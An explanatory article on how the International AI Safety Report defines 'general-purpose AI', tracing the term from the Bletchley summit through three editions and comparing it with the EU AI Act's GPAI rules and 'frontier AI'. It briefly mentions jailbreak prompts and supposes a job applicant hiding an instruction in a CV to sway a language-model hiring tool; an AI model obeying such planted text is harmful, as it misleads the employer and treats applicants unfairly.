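# How the International AI Safety Report defines "general-purpose AI"

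## What the International AI Safety Report is and why it needed a definition

The International AI Safety Report defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The Report is a series of scientific assessments that governments commissioned in 2023 and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. It summarizes published research on what such AI can do, what harm it might cause and how people can limit that harm. Because the Report covers only general-purpose AI, this one-sentence definition determines which technology the risk assessment includes. The definition covers a chatbot that an employer uses to screen job applications but not a program that can only rank them, even if both wrongly reject the same people.

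### The Bletchley mandate

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A week earlier, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had proposed a global expert panel on the state of AI science. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said the idea drew on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body through which scientists assess climate research for governments. He also announced that Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had agreed to chair the first report.

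A one-page statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), commissioned the report. The statement was about "frontier AI", roughly the most capable models of the day. The countries at the summit wanted a summary of existing research with a "narrowly defined scope", and they ruled out policy recommendations. The report's purpose, to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, matched a commitment they had made the day before in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

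Sources differ on how many countries commissioned the Report, but the safest figure is 29 plus the EU, as listed at the end of the commissioning statement. The list under the Declaration has 28 countries plus the EU, because it omits Mexico. The UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says 30 nations agreed at Bletchley. That number fits the Report's expert panel better than the summit, because New Zealand is on neither summit list but had a seat on the panel by May 2024. It joined the Declaration that October.

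### Who writes it, and who set the scope

In February 2024, ministers announced a new name for the project, the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, which dropped the word "frontier" (UK government, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, 2024). The project's rules, published the same day in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the Chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, including its wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by governments and international organisations, comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the Chair decides, and those who still disagree can ask for a footnote or an appendix. A secretariat at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) handles administration.

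One of these rules is that the writers should aim for comprehensive coverage of the AI systems "which are determined to be in scope". The Report therefore needed a definition, because the term "frontier AI" alone would not settle which systems those were.

In his foreword to the first edition, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (from here on the Interim Report), Bengio (2024) thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for commenting later on the full draft. According to the Interim Report, the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. Together with the rules, this makes it fairly clear that governments named frontier AI as the subject, their nominees advised on the scope, and Bengio and his writers then set it. Neither the rules nor the foreword identifies who first proposed the term "general-purpose AI". The writers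 explained that they chose this kind of AI because its capabilities had advanced fastest, researchers understood its risks less well, and the deadline was short.

The panel includes officials, academics and people from industry. Its first members included Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. It started with nominees from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) joined for the second publication. A US nominee still held a seat in July 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members* (2025), but the panel list in the 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has 29 countries and does not include the United States. That edition refers to "over 30 countries and international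 organisations", a total that passes 30 only because it includes the EU, the OECD and the UN. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in a web summary of *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the number of nations as 29.

AI companies comment on the drafts too. The reviewers whom Bengio and colleagues thank include some thirty civil society groups as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all make products that the definition covers. The writers had the final say on the 2025 edition, but industry and government both sent comments, and the writers adopted some of what reviewers sent. The UK government's assertion that neither industry nor government influenced the content is therefore too strong if taken literally.

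### The editions so far

The Interim Report came out in May 2024 and was first presented to the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May, according to *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). The cover gives the number of experts as 75, but most of them were advisers, and the writing group had 16 members.

The first full edition, the 2025 Report, followed on 29 January 2025, in time for the AI Action Summit in Paris that February. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gives the number of contributors as 96, which the UK government rounds up to 100. The writers stopped adding evidence on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3, which beat every earlier model on several of the hardest programming and reasoning tests. Bengio therefore added a note at the front warning readers that AI had advanced since the report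 was written.

In autumn 2025 the team began to issue Key Updates, short reports between the full editions. Bengio (2025) wrote in the *First Key Update* to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that a single yearly publication could not keep up when significant changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks. That update, published in October, covered new training techniques that let AI systems reason step by step and work alone for longer.

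The 2026 Report, the latest full edition, appeared on 3 February 2026, ahead of India's AI Impact Summit later that month, with contributions from more than 100 experts (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). For this edition, Bengio consulted widely and then narrowed the focus to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do. The next summit in the series will take place in Geneva in 2027 (ANI, *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva*, 2026). Bengio also co-chairs a separate UN scientific panel on AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) covers that panel's first findings.

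### Model, system, fine-tuning, narrow AI

The definition makes little sense without four technical terms, which the writers explain in the introductions to the first two editions.

An *AI model*, such as GPT-4, is the trained program at the core of an application. Developers train it instead of writing out its behaviour by hand. For example, they might give the model the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and have it predict the 501st. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its next predictions. An *AI system* is what people use, and it combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. The ChatGPT app is a system, and it used GPT-4 when the Interim Report came out.

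Others draw the line between model and system elsewhere, or don't draw it at all. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and concluded that neither term has a clear and consistent definition. The problem is worse for "model": they found 43 definitions of it and its variants, compared with 83 for "system". They propose defining a model as the trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus everything around it, including the interface. This is close to the Report's usage.

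The difference between a model and a system can have practical consequences. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, GPT-3.5. The authority let ChatGPT return after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. But Sun and colleagues observe that the data may have stayed embedded in the model, where changes to the system could not remove it. The International AI Safety Report avoids this sort of gap by covering risks from both models and systems.

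*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a much smaller set of data. For example, a bank can take a language model trained on web text and fine-tune it on old customer enquiries so that it answers the way the bank's staff would. The International AI Safety Report lists three ways of adapting a model: fine-tuning it, prompting it in particular ways, and building it into a larger system.

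*Narrow AI* is AI that specialises in one task or a few very similar ones, such as the face recognition that unlocks a phone. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) points out that such a program is useless without an image and that its training limits what else it can recognise. The paper contrasts it with AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on the language model GPT-3. Although the game had one purpose, players who typed the right prompts got it to do all the other things GPT-3 could do, so giving a general model a narrow job does not reliably make it narrow.

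### Where the term came from

The term "general-purpose AI" was still new when Bengio's group adopted it. Uuk and colleagues write that people rarely used it before the EU began work on the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for that law relied heavily on the idea that an AI system has a purpose. A regulator can ask how dangerous it is to use a system built for screening job applicants, but a system that can also translate contracts and write poems has no single use to assess.

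The member states tried to fill this gap in 2022. The French presidency's wording, reproduced in *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a general-purpose system as one that its provider intends for "generally applicable functions such as image and speech recognition", and also listed question answering, translation and other functions. (The same paper places this definition under artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that equals people at nearly every mental task. This confusion was common enough that the Interim Report warned against it.) The Council's text of December 2022 kept the list and added that open-source release made no difference to whether a system qualified.

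The list was the weak point, because a program that only recognises images is a clear example of narrow AI. Uuk and colleagues thought the wording might even cover linear regression, a statistical method that fits a line to data. They also cited a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said their own products were general-purpose AI under the draft, and 13% were not sure.

Several outsiders offered replacements. In 2022, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and colleagues proposed that the term should mean a system that can do "a range of distinct tasks", or that people can adapt to do them. At least some of those tasks had to be ones that nobody had deliberately trained it for. Without that last condition, their definition is very nearly the one in the Interim Report two years later, though it is unclear whether the report took it from Gutierrez. Gahntz and Pershan based their proposal on the lack of any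 specific intended purpose, while Engler and Renda based theirs on training with especially large datasets. Moës proposed a numerical threshold, either a pass mark on an official EU test of generality or the foreseeable ability to do about ten tasks from an official list.

Every proposal that refers to many tasks needs a way to tell one task from another, which is difficult. Uuk and colleagues looked at existing lists that a regulator might use. O\*NET, a database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements at its finest level and some 300 work activities at a coarser one, and it lists "recommending" an economic policy and "advising" on one as separate tasks. A model's score would therefore depend on which list the regulator picked. Counting tasks also ignores quality, since a crude autocomplete program could in theory write a whole report, only very badly. Uuk and colleagues therefore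 added three other tests: how well a system performs the tasks, how easily it learns new ones, and whether it develops unplanned abilities as it grows. They recommended all four tests as a starting point but did not set a threshold for any.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. EU legislators had not expected this, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). In June 2023, the European Parliament's draft added a definition of a second term alongside "general-purpose AI system", which was "foundation model". Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University had introduced this second term in 2021 for models that learn from data on an unprecedented scale and then serve as the base for many applications. These models differ from earlier AI in that their behaviour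 emerges from the training data instead of explicit design, and one model replaces the many that developers used to build for separate tasks.

The two terms cover much the same technology but define it differently. "Foundation model" describes how developers make a model and what others build on it, while "general-purpose AI" describes what the technology can do, however it was made, and applies equally to a finished product and the model inside it. The EU's legislators kept only "general-purpose AI" after a 36-hour negotiation that ended on 8 December 2023. A month earlier, the Bletchley Declaration had used both terms in its account of frontier AI, with foundation models as one kind of general-purpose model, so Bengio's writers already had the broader term in their founding documents. Bommasani joined the writing group for the Interim Report and has been in it for every full edition since.

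## The wording of the definition and how it sorts AI systems

The introduction to the 2025 Report gives the fullest version of the definition, with separate criteria for models and systems. An AI model is general-purpose if it "can perform, or can be adapted to perform ...". It still counts after someone adapts it to do mainly a narrower set of tasks. An AI system is general-purpose if it is based on a general-purpose model. The definition covers much more than chatbots, mostly because of the word "adapted".

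### What each clause does

The words "can perform" set a test of ability, regardless of what the developer built the model for, whereas the EU draft of 2022 depended on the functions that a provider intended. Nobody can observe an ability directly. The Interim Report explains that researchers can only infer what a model can do from how it behaves with particular inputs. Users have often found new abilities after a model's release, for example by prompting it to "think step-by-step", and a system can gain new abilities when it is given a web browser. A model could therefore be general-purpose for some time before anyone noticed.

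The phrase "can be adapted to perform" extends the definition to unfinished models. After its first round of training, a language model mostly continues whatever text it receives, and developers usually fine-tune it before they offer it as an assistant, but it already counts under this clause. The 2025 Report gives fine-tuning, prompting and integration into a larger system as examples of adaptation, so other methods may also qualify. The only hint of a limit is its statement that fine-tuning uses a dataset "significantly smaller" than the one used in earlier training. Someone who retrains a model on as much data as its developer used has arguably built a new model.

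The definition doesn't limit how much work the adaptation may take, and engineers can adapt almost any neural network to some other job. For instance, they can retrain a program that recognises animal species to spot skin diseases or damaged machine parts. The 2025 Report's glossary gives species classification as an example of narrow AI, so the writers clearly don't want to include such programs, but the adaptation clause alone would not exclude them. Perhaps they mean that adaptation has to be easy compared with the original training, but they don't state this.

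The rule that an adapted model "still counts" applies however many times a model is adapted, because each adapted model remains a general-purpose model and anything made from it counts too. One company might fine-tune a language model for legal work, and another might fine-tune the result for tenancy agreements and sell a tool that only looks for missing signatures. Both models and the tool would count as general-purpose AI.

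This rule makes good technical sense because further training often hides abilities without removing them. The International AI Safety Report describes this problem with "unlearning", a set of methods for deleting dangerous skills from a model. Current methods often only suppress the skill, and people can reactivate it. AI Dungeon is a harmless example of hidden abilities, since players got the fantasy game to do other things GPT-3 could do.

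The rule is less clear for distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. A small email classifier trained on a language model's labels may repeat the language model's mistakes. But if its developers trained it from scratch, it contains none of the language model's parameters, so it would be hard to call it an adapted version.

The definition has no separate test of what a system can do as a product. If a railway company puts a language model behind a filter that blocks every question except those about train times, the enquiry service still counts as general-purpose AI.

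### Why one type of data or one field is enough

A *modality* is a kind of data that a model can take in or produce, such as text, images or sound. General-purpose AI needs only one. The International AI Safety Report explains that the test is the variety of tasks, and a model that handles only text can translate, summarise and write computer code. Having several modalities isn't enough, since a dictation program handles both speech and text but does only one job.

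A system can also meet the definition by doing varied tasks within a single field. In the Interim Report, Bengio and his team gave the example of structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They reasoned that protein models meet the definition because these models can predict how a protein folds, generate useful new proteins and do various related tasks. In 2025 they added that the tasks within a field must be "sufficiently distinct".

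Most general-purpose AI is therefore far from artificial general intelligence (AGI), despite the similar name. Any AGI would be general-purpose AI, but it would also have to meet a much higher standard. AGI has no agreed definition, but the report uses the term for AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks, such as research, writing and programming. General-purpose AI does not have to match human performance, so a protein model can qualify even if it cannot write a sentence. The Interim Report calls general-purpose AI "a much weaker concept", and the 2025 report notes that several existing models and systems already meet the definition.

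### How many tasks, how distinct and how well

None of the three editions' definitions or glossaries gives a minimum number of tasks, a test for whether two tasks are distinct, or a standard for how well a model must do the tasks.

The lack of a quality standard seems to be deliberate, or at least consistent. The Interim Report says that five years earlier the leading "general-purpose AI language models" could rarely produce a coherent paragraph. Bengio and his team evidently thought that a model could be general-purpose and still perform poorly at nearly every task. This helps in describing the history of the technology, but readers can learn little from the label about what a model can do in practice.

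It is harder to say what counts as a distinct task. Every edition lists image generators such as DALL-E 3, which turns a written description into a picture, as general-purpose AI. That could be one task or many, because the picture might be a logo, a portrait or a floor plan. If those count as separate tasks, a translation program would also be general-purpose, because it can translate recipes, contracts and love letters. Uuk and colleagues met this problem when they tried to count tasks with existing databases, and the International AI Safety Report has not solved it.

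The definitions also leave a gap between narrow AI and general-purpose AI. A program that transcribes speech, identifies the speaker and detects the speaker's mood does more than "a few very similar tasks" but hardly performs a wide variety. In practice, readers have to rely on the examples, which work for a chess program or a leading chatbot but give little help with anything in between.

### How the wording changed

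In a note at the end of the 2024 Interim Report, Bengio wrote that the variety of AI makes it hard to define any subgroup "cleanly", and he promised that the next report would give a more detailed account of what was in and out of scope. The 2025 Report mostly does this, but the 2026 Report has a shorter and looser definition.

| | Interim Report (May 2024) | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
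| Main test | Can do a wide variety of tasks, or people can adapt it to do so | Same | Can do "a variety of tasks" and is not specialised for one "function or domain" |
| Specialised versions of a general model | Systems built on them count | The models count, and so do systems built on them | No rule in the definition |
| Variety within one field | Enough | Enough if the tasks are "sufficiently distinct" | Not enough by the wording, but enough in the table of examples |
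| Glossary entry | None | Systems "designed to" do many tasks "across various domains" | Same as the main test |
| Focus within general-purpose AI | At least as capable as the most advanced, such as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra | At least as capable as the most advanced, such as GPT-4o, AlphaFold 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro | "Most capable" systems, with no models named as the measure |

The change to the rule on specialised versions closed a small gap. In the Interim Report, a system counted if its model was either general-purpose or a specialised one "derived from a general-purpose model", but the specialised model had to pass the ordinary test of variety to count on its own. If a hospital fine-tuned a language model to write discharge letters and published only the model, it was unclear whether the definition covered the model before someone built an application around it. The 2025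 report applies the rule to the model instead of the system, so the hospital's model counts with or without an application.

The glossary of the 2025 Report defines the term differently from the introduction. The glossary entry mentions only systems, and its phrase "designed to" brings back the developer's intention, which the introduction leaves out. The entry also requires tasks "across various domains", which would exclude AlphaFold 3, one of the introduction's own examples. These differences probably come from careless summarising rather than a second policy, because the first chapter refers readers to the introduction for the detailed definition.

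In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues state the definition in four main places, with small differences. The scope statement and the executive summary have "a wide variety of tasks", and the scope statement adds "across different contexts". The first chapter and the glossary omit "wide". None of the four repeats the rule on specialised versions, but the writers probably still apply it, since their table of examples includes Claude Code, a programming tool, and OpenScholar, which answers questions from scientific papers. Both have a fairly specific purpose, and the obvious reason to include them is that they run on general language models.

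The Key Update of October 2025 came out between these two editions. In its foreword, Bengio uses the term "general-purpose AI systems" without redefining it.

### AlphaFold 3 in the 2026 Report

The main text of the 2025 Report contrasts general-purpose AI with AI specialised for one function. This gave a clear basis for including AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, because variety within structural biology was enough. The matching passage in the 2026 Report changes the contrast to AI "specialised for one specific function or domain", which should exclude AlphaFold 3 because everything it does belongs to one domain. Yet the table on the next page lists it as general-purpose AI, along with three other biological models, Amplify, CellFM and Evo 2.

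In a note under the table, Bengio and colleagues say that models that predict structures for diverse classes of molecules qualify as general-purpose because people can adapt them for a variety of tasks. Their examples are predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind, and designing cyclic peptides (short ring-shaped chains of amino acids).

This is a fair argument that AlphaFold 3 has more than one function, but it doesn't show that AlphaFold 3 works in more than one domain, because all these tasks are about biological molecules. The note also describes what "models trained to predict protein structure" can do as a group, while the definition applies to each model separately. If one protein model is good at finding binding sites and another at designing peptides, the group is versatile, but each model might still be fairly narrow.

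The glossary makes the problem worse by describing "AI-enabled biological and chemical tools" as "specialised AI models" trained on biological or chemical data. AlphaFold 3 fits this description well. The 2026 wording excludes specialisation in a domain, so "or domain" would have to be deleted to allow the argument that a model can be specialised in its data and general in its tasks. The 2025 writers held more or less that view.

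The simplest explanation is that the writers wanted to keep biological models in scope and shortened the definition without checking whether it still covered them. Such models are relevant to the 2026 Report's section on biological and chemical weapons, but the writers could have discussed AlphaFold 3 there without calling it general-purpose. The two earlier editions used evidence about narrow AI where it helped, while leaving the risks of narrow AI out of scope.

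### The capability condition

The 2024 Interim Report and the 2025 Report focus on AI "at least as capable as today's most advanced general-purpose AI", including future systems that might be more capable. The Interim Report gives GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples. The 2025 Report, published eight months later, replaces all three with GPT-4o, AlphaFold 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Taken literally, only the best model meets this condition, and the threshold rises whenever a better one appears. When the 2025 edition was published, the models it named as the most advanced, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were already behind OpenAI's o3, the subject of Bengio's late note to that edition. The writers must have meant a rough class of leading models, but they don't state how far behind the best a model can fall and still belong to it.

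AlphaFold 3 is an odd choice for this list because it can't be measured on the same scale as the other two. It can't attempt any of the tests in Bengio's note, which cover mathematics, abstract reasoning and programming, and a chatbot's score on those tests doesn't measure how well it predicts the shape of a protein. The condition makes sense only if each model is compared with others of its own kind, so someone has to decide what the kinds are. Bengio and his team counted more than ten modalities in 2024, including music, and it is unclear whether the best music generator would be in focus.

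A model can also drop out of focus while its risks stay the same. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, didn't become harder to misuse when GPT-4o came out. This problem is most serious for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2026 Report that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that its safeguards are easier to remove. It may even become more dangerous over time, as people find better ways to prompt it and build tools around it.

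The condition only describes the Report's focus, so an older language model still counts as general-purpose AI, and the Report uses evidence about older models. For example, the 2025 Report has a table of "jailbreaks", prompts that get a system to ignore its safety rules, most of which no longer work on the best systems. The 2026 phrase "most capable" keeps this flexibility and avoids the awkward comparison with named models, but it gives readers even less guidance about which systems are in focus.

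### Five examples

ChatGPT and the model inside it both clearly count as general-purpose AI, because the model can do a wide variety of tasks. Whether the app is in focus depends on the model it runs on. In January 2025, ChatGPT was in focus when it used GPT-4o, but probably not when it fell back on GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model.

Suppose two companies sell tools that mark job applications as suitable or unsuitable. The first company fine-tunes a language model on an employer's past hiring decisions. The second trains a small classifier from scratch on the same decisions. Under the 2025 definition, the first company's tool is general-purpose AI because its model is adapted from a general one. The Interim Report gives the same result through its rule for systems. The second company's tool is narrow AI in every edition, unless one reads "can be adapted" so broadly that nearly all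 neural networks qualify.

The two tools do the same job and might reject the same people for the same bad reasons. They differ only in the origin of the model. The EU AI Act, by contrast, regulates hiring tools according to their use. Origin can affect risk, though it makes no difference to someone the tool wrongly rejects. An applicant might hide an instruction in a CV that sways the language model but not the classifier, and a flaw in the original language model could turn up in every other tool that companies build on it.

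The first company's tool also shows that a system can meet the definition without meeting the capability condition. If the company started from a small, cheap language model, as it might well do for such a simple job, the tool is general-purpose AI but falls outside the report's focus.

The introduction to the 2025 Report classes AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose and within the report's focus, but under that edition's glossary it is not general-purpose. In the 2026 Report, AlphaFold 3 does not meet the definition in the text but still appears in the table.

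The last example is a credit-scoring model that a bank trains on its own loan records to estimate whether a borrower will repay. It does one task and was not adapted from a general-purpose model, so it is narrow AI. If the bank replaced it with a language model fine-tuned on the same records, the new model would be general-purpose AI under the 2025 definition, even if every customer's score stayed the same.

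## How the definition compares with the EU AI Act and with "frontier AI"

The EU AI Act would treat the bank's two credit-scoring models alike, because it classes credit scoring as a high-risk use regardless of the kind of AI involved. But the Act also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which apply whatever people use them for. Its definition of these models looks much like the one in the International AI Safety Report but is stricter in several places, mainly because it has to establish who has which legal duties, while the Report's definition only has to make clear what the Report covers.

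### The AI Act's definitions

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. The article mentions self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data, but models trained in other ways can also qualify.

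Recital 97 of the AI Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's articles, distinguishes models from systems much as the Report does.

| | 2025 Report | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | "A wide variety of tasks" | "A wide range of distinct tasks" |
| Quality | No standard | The model must do the tasks "competently" |
| Adaptation | A model counts if people can adapt it to do the tasks | No such clause, but developers must be able to build the model into a variety of systems |
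| Systems | Count if they are based on a general-purpose model | Count only if they can also serve a variety of purposes |
| Models in research before release | Count | Do not count |
| Legal effect | None | Duties for the company that supplies the model |

The word "competently" in the EU AI Act's definition excludes some models that the Report includes, such as the barely coherent early language models that the Interim Report called general-purpose. But neither "competently" nor "significant generality" has a precise meaning. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that "significant generality" is still undefined.

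The two definitions differ most on systems. Article 3(66) of the AI Act, explained in *Recital 100*, requires a general-purpose AI system to be based on a GPAI model and to have "the capability to serve a variety of purposes". The railway enquiry service that only answers questions about train times is therefore general-purpose AI in the Report but not a general-purpose AI system under the Act. The language model inside it is still a GPAI model, and its supplier keeps its duties under the Act.

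The Act's research exclusion covers models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release. Recital 97 adds that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect anyone's rights. The Report's definition has no such exception, so it covers a powerful model that its developer never releases. This makes sense for a risk assessment, since such a model could still be stolen or malfunction.

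Companies that supply GPAI models in the EU must document how they made them, give technical information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

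Recital 99 of the AI Act gives large generative models as a typical example of GPAI models because they "allow for flexible generation of content", such as text or images, that suits many different tasks. The 2025 Report has a nearly identical sentence, which the Interim Report lacks. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, between the two editions, so Bengio's team could have taken the sentence from it. But this is unconfirmed, and the timing is weak evidence because the European Parliament had already voted for the Act two months before the Interim Report came out.

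### The Commission's guidelines

Article 3(63) doesn't give companies a practical test for whether the Act applies to them. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the European Commission chose an "indicative criterion" because it decided that it could not feasibly list the tasks a GPAI model must perform. A model should count if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A FLOP is a single calculation, such as one multiplication.

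The Commission chose training computation, or "compute", because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, and a model with ten billion reaches it after about 1.7 trillion. The one-billion figure comes from recital 98, under which models of at least that size should count as general if they are trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision.

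The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). The Commission raised it because its example models below 10^23 FLOP came from academics and non-profit groups, who had trained them only for research.

The requirement about outputs is based on the idea that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission thought image and video generators usually have a narrower range of abilities, but it included them because they can produce so many kinds of picture. It thus treats different kinds of picture as different tasks, which more or less answers the question the Report leaves open about DALL-E 3.

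A model that meets the criterion is not a GPAI model if it can only do a narrow set of tasks. An unusually general model can be one even if it fails the criterion. Most of the Commission's examples of models outside the definition are specialised models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. Models that play chess or model the weather fail the criterion because they produce none of the listed outputs. Models that transcribe speech, sharpen images or write songs meet it, but the Commission would exclude them if that is all they can do well.

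If a logo and a portrait are different enough to make an image generator general, it is hard to see why an advertising jingle and a funeral hymn don't do the same for a song generator. Compute can't settle this, because applying the exceptions requires counting tasks, which Uuk and colleagues had already found difficult. The criterion still spares most companies from counting, since an ordinary language model above the threshold will nearly always qualify. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

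### AlphaFold 3 and a fine-tuned language model

AlphaFold 3 is probably not a GPAI model under the Act, although two editions of the Report list it as general-purpose AI. It produces the three-dimensional structures of molecules, so it fails the Commission's criterion however much compute its training took, and it could qualify only through the exception for unusually general models. The 2026 Report argues that people can adapt such models for a variety of tasks, but Article 3(63) concerns what a model can already do competently. The Commission's example of models for "weather patterns or physical systems" also suggests that variety within one science is not enough.

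The fine-tuned hiring tool from the previous section is harder to classify. Under the 2025 Report, the adapted model remains general-purpose. Under the Act, the original language model is a GPAI model, but a version that can now only mark applications as suitable or unsuitable might not be. If that version still has its other abilities but they are hidden, its status under the Act is less clear.

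This makes little difference to the company that adapted the model. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the modification has to use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. When a company retrains all of a model's parameters, compute grows roughly in line with the amount of data, so it would need about a third as much data as the original developer used. An employer's past hiring decisions would contain far less data than that. The company would still have to follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems, because it sells a recruitment tool.

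The one-third rule sets a numerical limit on how much retraining still counts as adaptation, which the Report leaves vague. But the Commission uses the rule to determine who is responsible for a model, whereas the Report's definition concerns whether the model is still general-purpose. If the original developer does the further training, the Commission regards the result as the same model, however much compute the developer adds.

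The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the definition of a GPAI model has probably not changed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release, issued when members approved the amendments in June, described them as simplifications that kept the law's main provisions. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists a new ban on AI that creates non-consensual sexual images, such as "nudification" apps. Both descriptions are too general to rule out a small change to the definition's wording. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, still describes the law as regulating AI systems by their risks and GPAI models by their capabilities.

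### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The Act sets stricter rules for the most advanced models, which it calls GPAI models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for an ordinary GPAI model. Providers of models in this class must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

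A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, but it can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards. The Commission says the required level of capability will rise as technology advances, so this part of the Act works much like the Report's capability condition. Unlike the Report, the Act has a compute threshold as a starting point and an authority that can decide doubtful cases.

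The Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to these high-impact capabilities and has a significant effect on the EU market. The effect can come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights, for example, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products that depend on the model. The Report uses the same term for risks from the widespread deployment of AI across society, such as disruption to the labour market. The 2026 Report notes this difference.

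A risk can be systemic under the Act but not in the Report, or the reverse. If one of the most advanced models helped someone make a dangerous virus, that would clearly be a systemic risk under the Act, but it would fall under malicious use in the Report. Job losses from thousands of firms replacing their clerks with cheap, mediocre language models would be a systemic risk in the Report, but probably not under the Act, because they don't depend on the capabilities of the most advanced models.

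### "Frontier AI" from Bletchley to Seoul

The term "frontier AI" is closer to the Act's category of GPAI models with systemic risk than to its basic definition of a GPAI model. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 applied the term to "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that could perform a wide variety of tasks, and to "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". It limited the term to models "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

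The International AI Safety Report defines general-purpose AI solely by the wide variety of tasks it can perform, a criterion kept from the definition of "frontier AI". The Report also keeps that definition's comparison with the most advanced models, but only in its capability condition, which limits only the Report's focus. A small, outdated chatbot therefore counts as general-purpose AI, though it was never frontier AI.

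The Report's definition drops the dangerous narrow AI that the Bletchley Declaration included in frontier AI. The Declaration gives no examples of it, but expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, so a program that can only design toxins would be an obvious candidate. Such a program could be frontier AI under the Declaration, though it is unclear which "most advanced models" it should be compared with. The Report's definition would exclude it however dangerous it was. The Report does count versatile biological models such as AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, but their inclusion depends on how many things they can do rather than on the potential for harm that worried the governments at Bletchley.

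The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, also dropped narrow AI. In them, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models. This is very close to the Interim Report's definition and capability condition combined, and the two documents came out within days of each other.

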